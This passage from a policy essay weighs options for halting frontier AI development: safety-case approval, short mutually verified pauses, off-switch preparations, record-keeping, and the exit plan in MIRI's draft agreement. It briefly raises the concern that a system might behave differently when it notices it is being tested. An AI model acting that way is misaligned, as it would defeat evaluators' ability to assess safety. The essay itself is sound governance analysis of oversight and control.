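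Companies could start preparing their evidence before Congress acts, and Marcus thinks the high bar would give them an incentive to do the necessary research. The rule also applies to each system separately, so approving one developer's model doesn't lift the ban for the others.

Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about this approach within one country. Aviation regulators certify aircraft without building any, and manufacturers still compete. An AI regulator could review a company's safety case (a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough) without controlling the system or passing its secrets to competitors. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) recommends similar checkpoints for a single national project. A board of technical experts, with legal authority from Congress, would approve or reject the training of new models. A separate team would estimate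 the probability of catastrophe at each checkpoint, so that the people managing the risks would not also be measuring them.

The approach depends on a standard that is meaningful but that developers can meet. Bostrom thinks such a rule might be better than an outright ban in theory, but that officials would find it hard to write sensible criteria precisely enough. Passing a set of tests would not be enough. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) argue in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* that testing alone cannot justify very high confidence in a system, and that assessors also need to thoroughly understand its internal design and operation.

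If a system passes n independent tests without a failure, an assessor can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3 in n. To show with that confidence that fewer than one use in a million ends in disaster, a developer would need about three million tests without one. The tests would also have to resemble real use, and the system would have to behave the same way when it noticed that it was being tested. The alternative is to understand how the system works, but Scher and colleagues describe the inner workings of current models as effectively opaque. If "high assurance" means what it does for aircraft, nobody could meet Aguirre's condition today, and his rule would begin as a ban. With a much lower standard, the authority might approve something dangerous.

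Rivalry between countries adds a further problem, which Carlsmith considers one of the main obstacles to a cooperative halt. To judge an American safety case, an international body would need to see how the American system works. Some of the body's staff would be Chinese or might secretly work for China, so American officials would expect the methods to leak. Any covert project could then use those methods to get more from its hidden chips. In the example, a process meant to raise q would also raise f.

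MIRI's draft partly avoids this problem for the medium-sized training runs it allows, because inspectors would review sensitive data in person at a secure site, and developers could use only approved methods. But a frontier system would contain newer methods that are much more valuable to steal. Carlsmith suggests that AI-assisted checks or more thoroughly neutral evaluators might help, but he doesn't claim to have a solution.

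### Short pauses that both sides can check

Bostrom suggests a smaller agreement for the case where American and Chinese projects are about equally advanced and close to developing dangerous systems. Neither could pause alone without falling behind, but both could suspend large training runs for a fixed period and use the time to work on critical safety problems. Inspectors could perhaps confirm that their biggest AI data centres were idle.

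A short pause doesn't need to be very tight, because a small hidden site can't do much in a few months. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents would need about three years for a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP, so it would complete about a sixth of the run in six months. A site ten times larger could finish in that time, but outsiders would very probably find it. Algorithms also have little time to improve. Carlsmith calculates that at recent rates of algorithmic progress, a cheat with 10% of the leader's compute would need a little over two years to reach a frozen frontier, and one with 1% would need about four and a half. A pause of months therefore wouldn't need a ban on research, though automated research could shorten these times.

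The pause could still be long enough to be useful. Bostrom expects researchers to learn most from a finished system. He models a few weeks or months of very rapid safety progress, then roughly a year of fast progress, then a long slowdown. If that is right, a pause of about a year at the right moment would provide much of the benefit of a far longer one. But Bostrom assumes this pattern, and developers would have to build the dangerous system before pausing.

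Carlsmith gives a reason to think the two countries might keep such an agreement. Suppose each government believes the chance of extinction is 50% if it races and wins, 60% if its rival wins, and 10% if neither races. If the rival is racing, it makes sense to race as well. If the rival has stopped, racing raises the risk of extinction from 10% to 50%. Suppose also that a government values a world it leads at 100, a world its rival leads at v, a shared outcome halfway between the two, and extinction at 0. Racing alone is then worth 50 and waiting is worth 45 + 0.45v, so waiting is better if v is above about 11. In that case, the government still needs convincing evidence that its rival has stopped, but it has no reason to cheat once it has that evidence.

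Carlsmith warns that this reasoning fails if one government doesn't believe in the danger, because it will then race whatever the other does. A short pause could also fail by coming too early. Bostrom notes that people may then conclude it was pointless and refuse to pause later, when it would matter. Idle data centres are also expensive. Many of the chips used for training also serve customers, so either people lose services they use every day or inspectors have to tell permitted use from forbidden training.

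### Building the means to stop

Governments could also prepare to halt AI development without halting it yet. Carlsmith calls this "building the brakes", and thinks the case for it is quite strong even for people who don't want to use them now. Malo Bourgon made the same point in testimony to Canadian MPs, published on openparliament.ca: "Building an off-switch doesn't mean it would shut down all AI development". He meant that governments should have the technical, institutional and legal capability to stop.

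Scher and colleagues list preparations that governments could begin now: tracking where AI chips are, paying for trial inspections, setting up hotlines between American and Chinese officials, and developing chips that report their location and the kind of work they are doing. Governments could also refrain from building covert data centres, which would make a later agreement harder to trust. These measures cost far less than a halt, and they leave nothing to repeal if AI turns out to be safe.

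In the two-period example, proceeding with good brakes needed an 82% chance of stopping in time to match a perfectly reliable pause. The tight and loose regimes are less reliable than that pause, so a lower chance of stopping in time is enough to match them. At D = 500, a 20% chance matches the better of the two regimes. The required chance rises to 46% at D = 1,000 and 70% at D = 2,000. These figures assume that a halt has no leaks once it starts.

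People who expect a moderate loss should therefore find this approach attractive, while those who fear extinction would need to be very confident that governments will notice the danger and act. Scher and colleagues don't have that confidence. They argue that nobody can reliably predict when a model will develop dangerous capabilities, so governments that plan to stop at the last moment could easily stop too late. Barnett's warning that governments may lose the ability to restrain AI applies here too.

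The same preparations could make an existing ban easier to lift. An official who knows that development can be stopped again has less to fear from allowing it to resume. Scher and colleagues mention stronger measures that their draft doesn't require. American and Chinese officials could install switches in each other's large clusters that would permanently disable them, or new chips could need regular approval from several countries to keep working. Either measure would lower f during a ban and could raise q when it ends. But a rival might use the switch in a dispute unrelated to AI, so military leaders on both sides would probably resist it.

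### Keeping records during a halt

A law that only forbids something gives the people who obey it no reason to report anything. Throughout a halt, governments could still require owners to register their chips, developers to log the work they are allowed to do, and employers to protect whistleblowers. Inspectors would then have up-to-date records to compare with what they found, and governments would already have a working system for supervising AI when the halt ended.

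Scher and colleagues include most of this in their draft. Its technical body could test the models that developers are still allowed to train, to see whether improved methods have made the existing limits too generous. The body's director could change important thresholds in an emergency, but according to MIRI's summary, the change would need the executive council's approval after 30 days. Retaliating against a whistleblower would violate the agreement. Each country would also set up a secure channel where researchers who discover a forbidden method by accident could report it instead of hiding it.

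The last measure would work badly alongside harsh criminal penalties. Under S. 5493, possessing a system with a listed trait could lead to 20 years in prison, so a researcher who came across such a system might delete the evidence and say nothing. A ban that relies on people reporting their own discoveries has to protect those who report promptly. Finding other jobs for researchers might also help. Scher and colleagues cite a centre set up in 1994 to find peaceful work for Soviet nuclear scientists, who might otherwise have sold their skills.

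The same principle applies to ordinary workplaces. If a ban took away an employer's AI hiring tool, the law could still require the employer to keep the old records and to document the decisions recruiters then made by hand. This would take up recruiters' time, and it would not reveal what they did on their own phones, but it would prevent the worst case, in which poorly documented human judgement replaces a well-logged tool.

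Record-keeping also tends to become permanent. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments could misuse central control of AI data centres and the tracking of researchers, but think unrestrained development carries a far greater risk of authoritarian rule. They suggest narrow powers, publicity and control by several countries as safeguards. A register of large chip clusters seems fairly harmless even if it outlives the ban, but a list of people whose jobs and conversations the state monitors is much more worrying and a good candidate for a sunset clause.

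### Does MIRI's agreement have an exit plan?

Some AI safety researchers object that MIRI's agreement explains how to stop AI development but not how to resume it. They prefer what they call a controlled takeoff, in which an international body would let developers build more powerful systems as long as the developers could show that the systems were under control. Researchers would then use those systems to speed up safety work.

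Defenders of the agreement reply that it creates a governing body that can change the rules. Once developers had credible safety cases, that body could judge them and approve further development. They argue that anything more specific would be guesswork today, and that people who know more should decide later. Scher and colleagues' outline of how events might unfold ends with two stages after the halt begins. The world first works on alignment, misuse, unemployment and the concentration of power, then puts the solutions into practice and builds superintelligence safely.

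The critics answer that a body that approved new systems would already be running a controlled takeoff, so the agreement only postpones the question. They also think the agreement would slow the research needed to answer it. Safety researchers learn a lot from experiments on capable models, and the agreement would stop anyone from training better ones. A defender can reply that researchers who need more compute could ask the governing body for it. The draft lets the technical body authorise some specialised training for safety purposes, but each request would be for an exception to a general prohibition.

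The defenders are right that nobody can write good technical criteria yet. But a body with the power to lift a ban may never use it, and here either the United States or China could block a change. The review conferences every three years don't solve this problem, because their task is to assess whether the agreement is achieving its purposes, mainly reducing the risk of extinction from superintelligence. A conference could correctly conclude that the agreement was working very well without considering whether it was still needed.

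An agreement with no planned end may also collapse. One supporter of a controlled takeoff, who had taken part in several war games of such a regime, said it often broke down. If that happened after ten years, countries would resume AI development with all the chips and methods they had accumulated, and probably little trust in one another.

Scher and colleagues could reduce this problem without choosing the final criteria now. They could require each review conference to vote on whether to relax the limits, publish every member's reasons, and state what evidence would change the result. The limits would stay in place unless the council agreed to change them, so a deadlock after bad news would not end the halt. A member determined to keep the ban could still demand evidence that nobody could produce, but it would have to do so publicly every three years.
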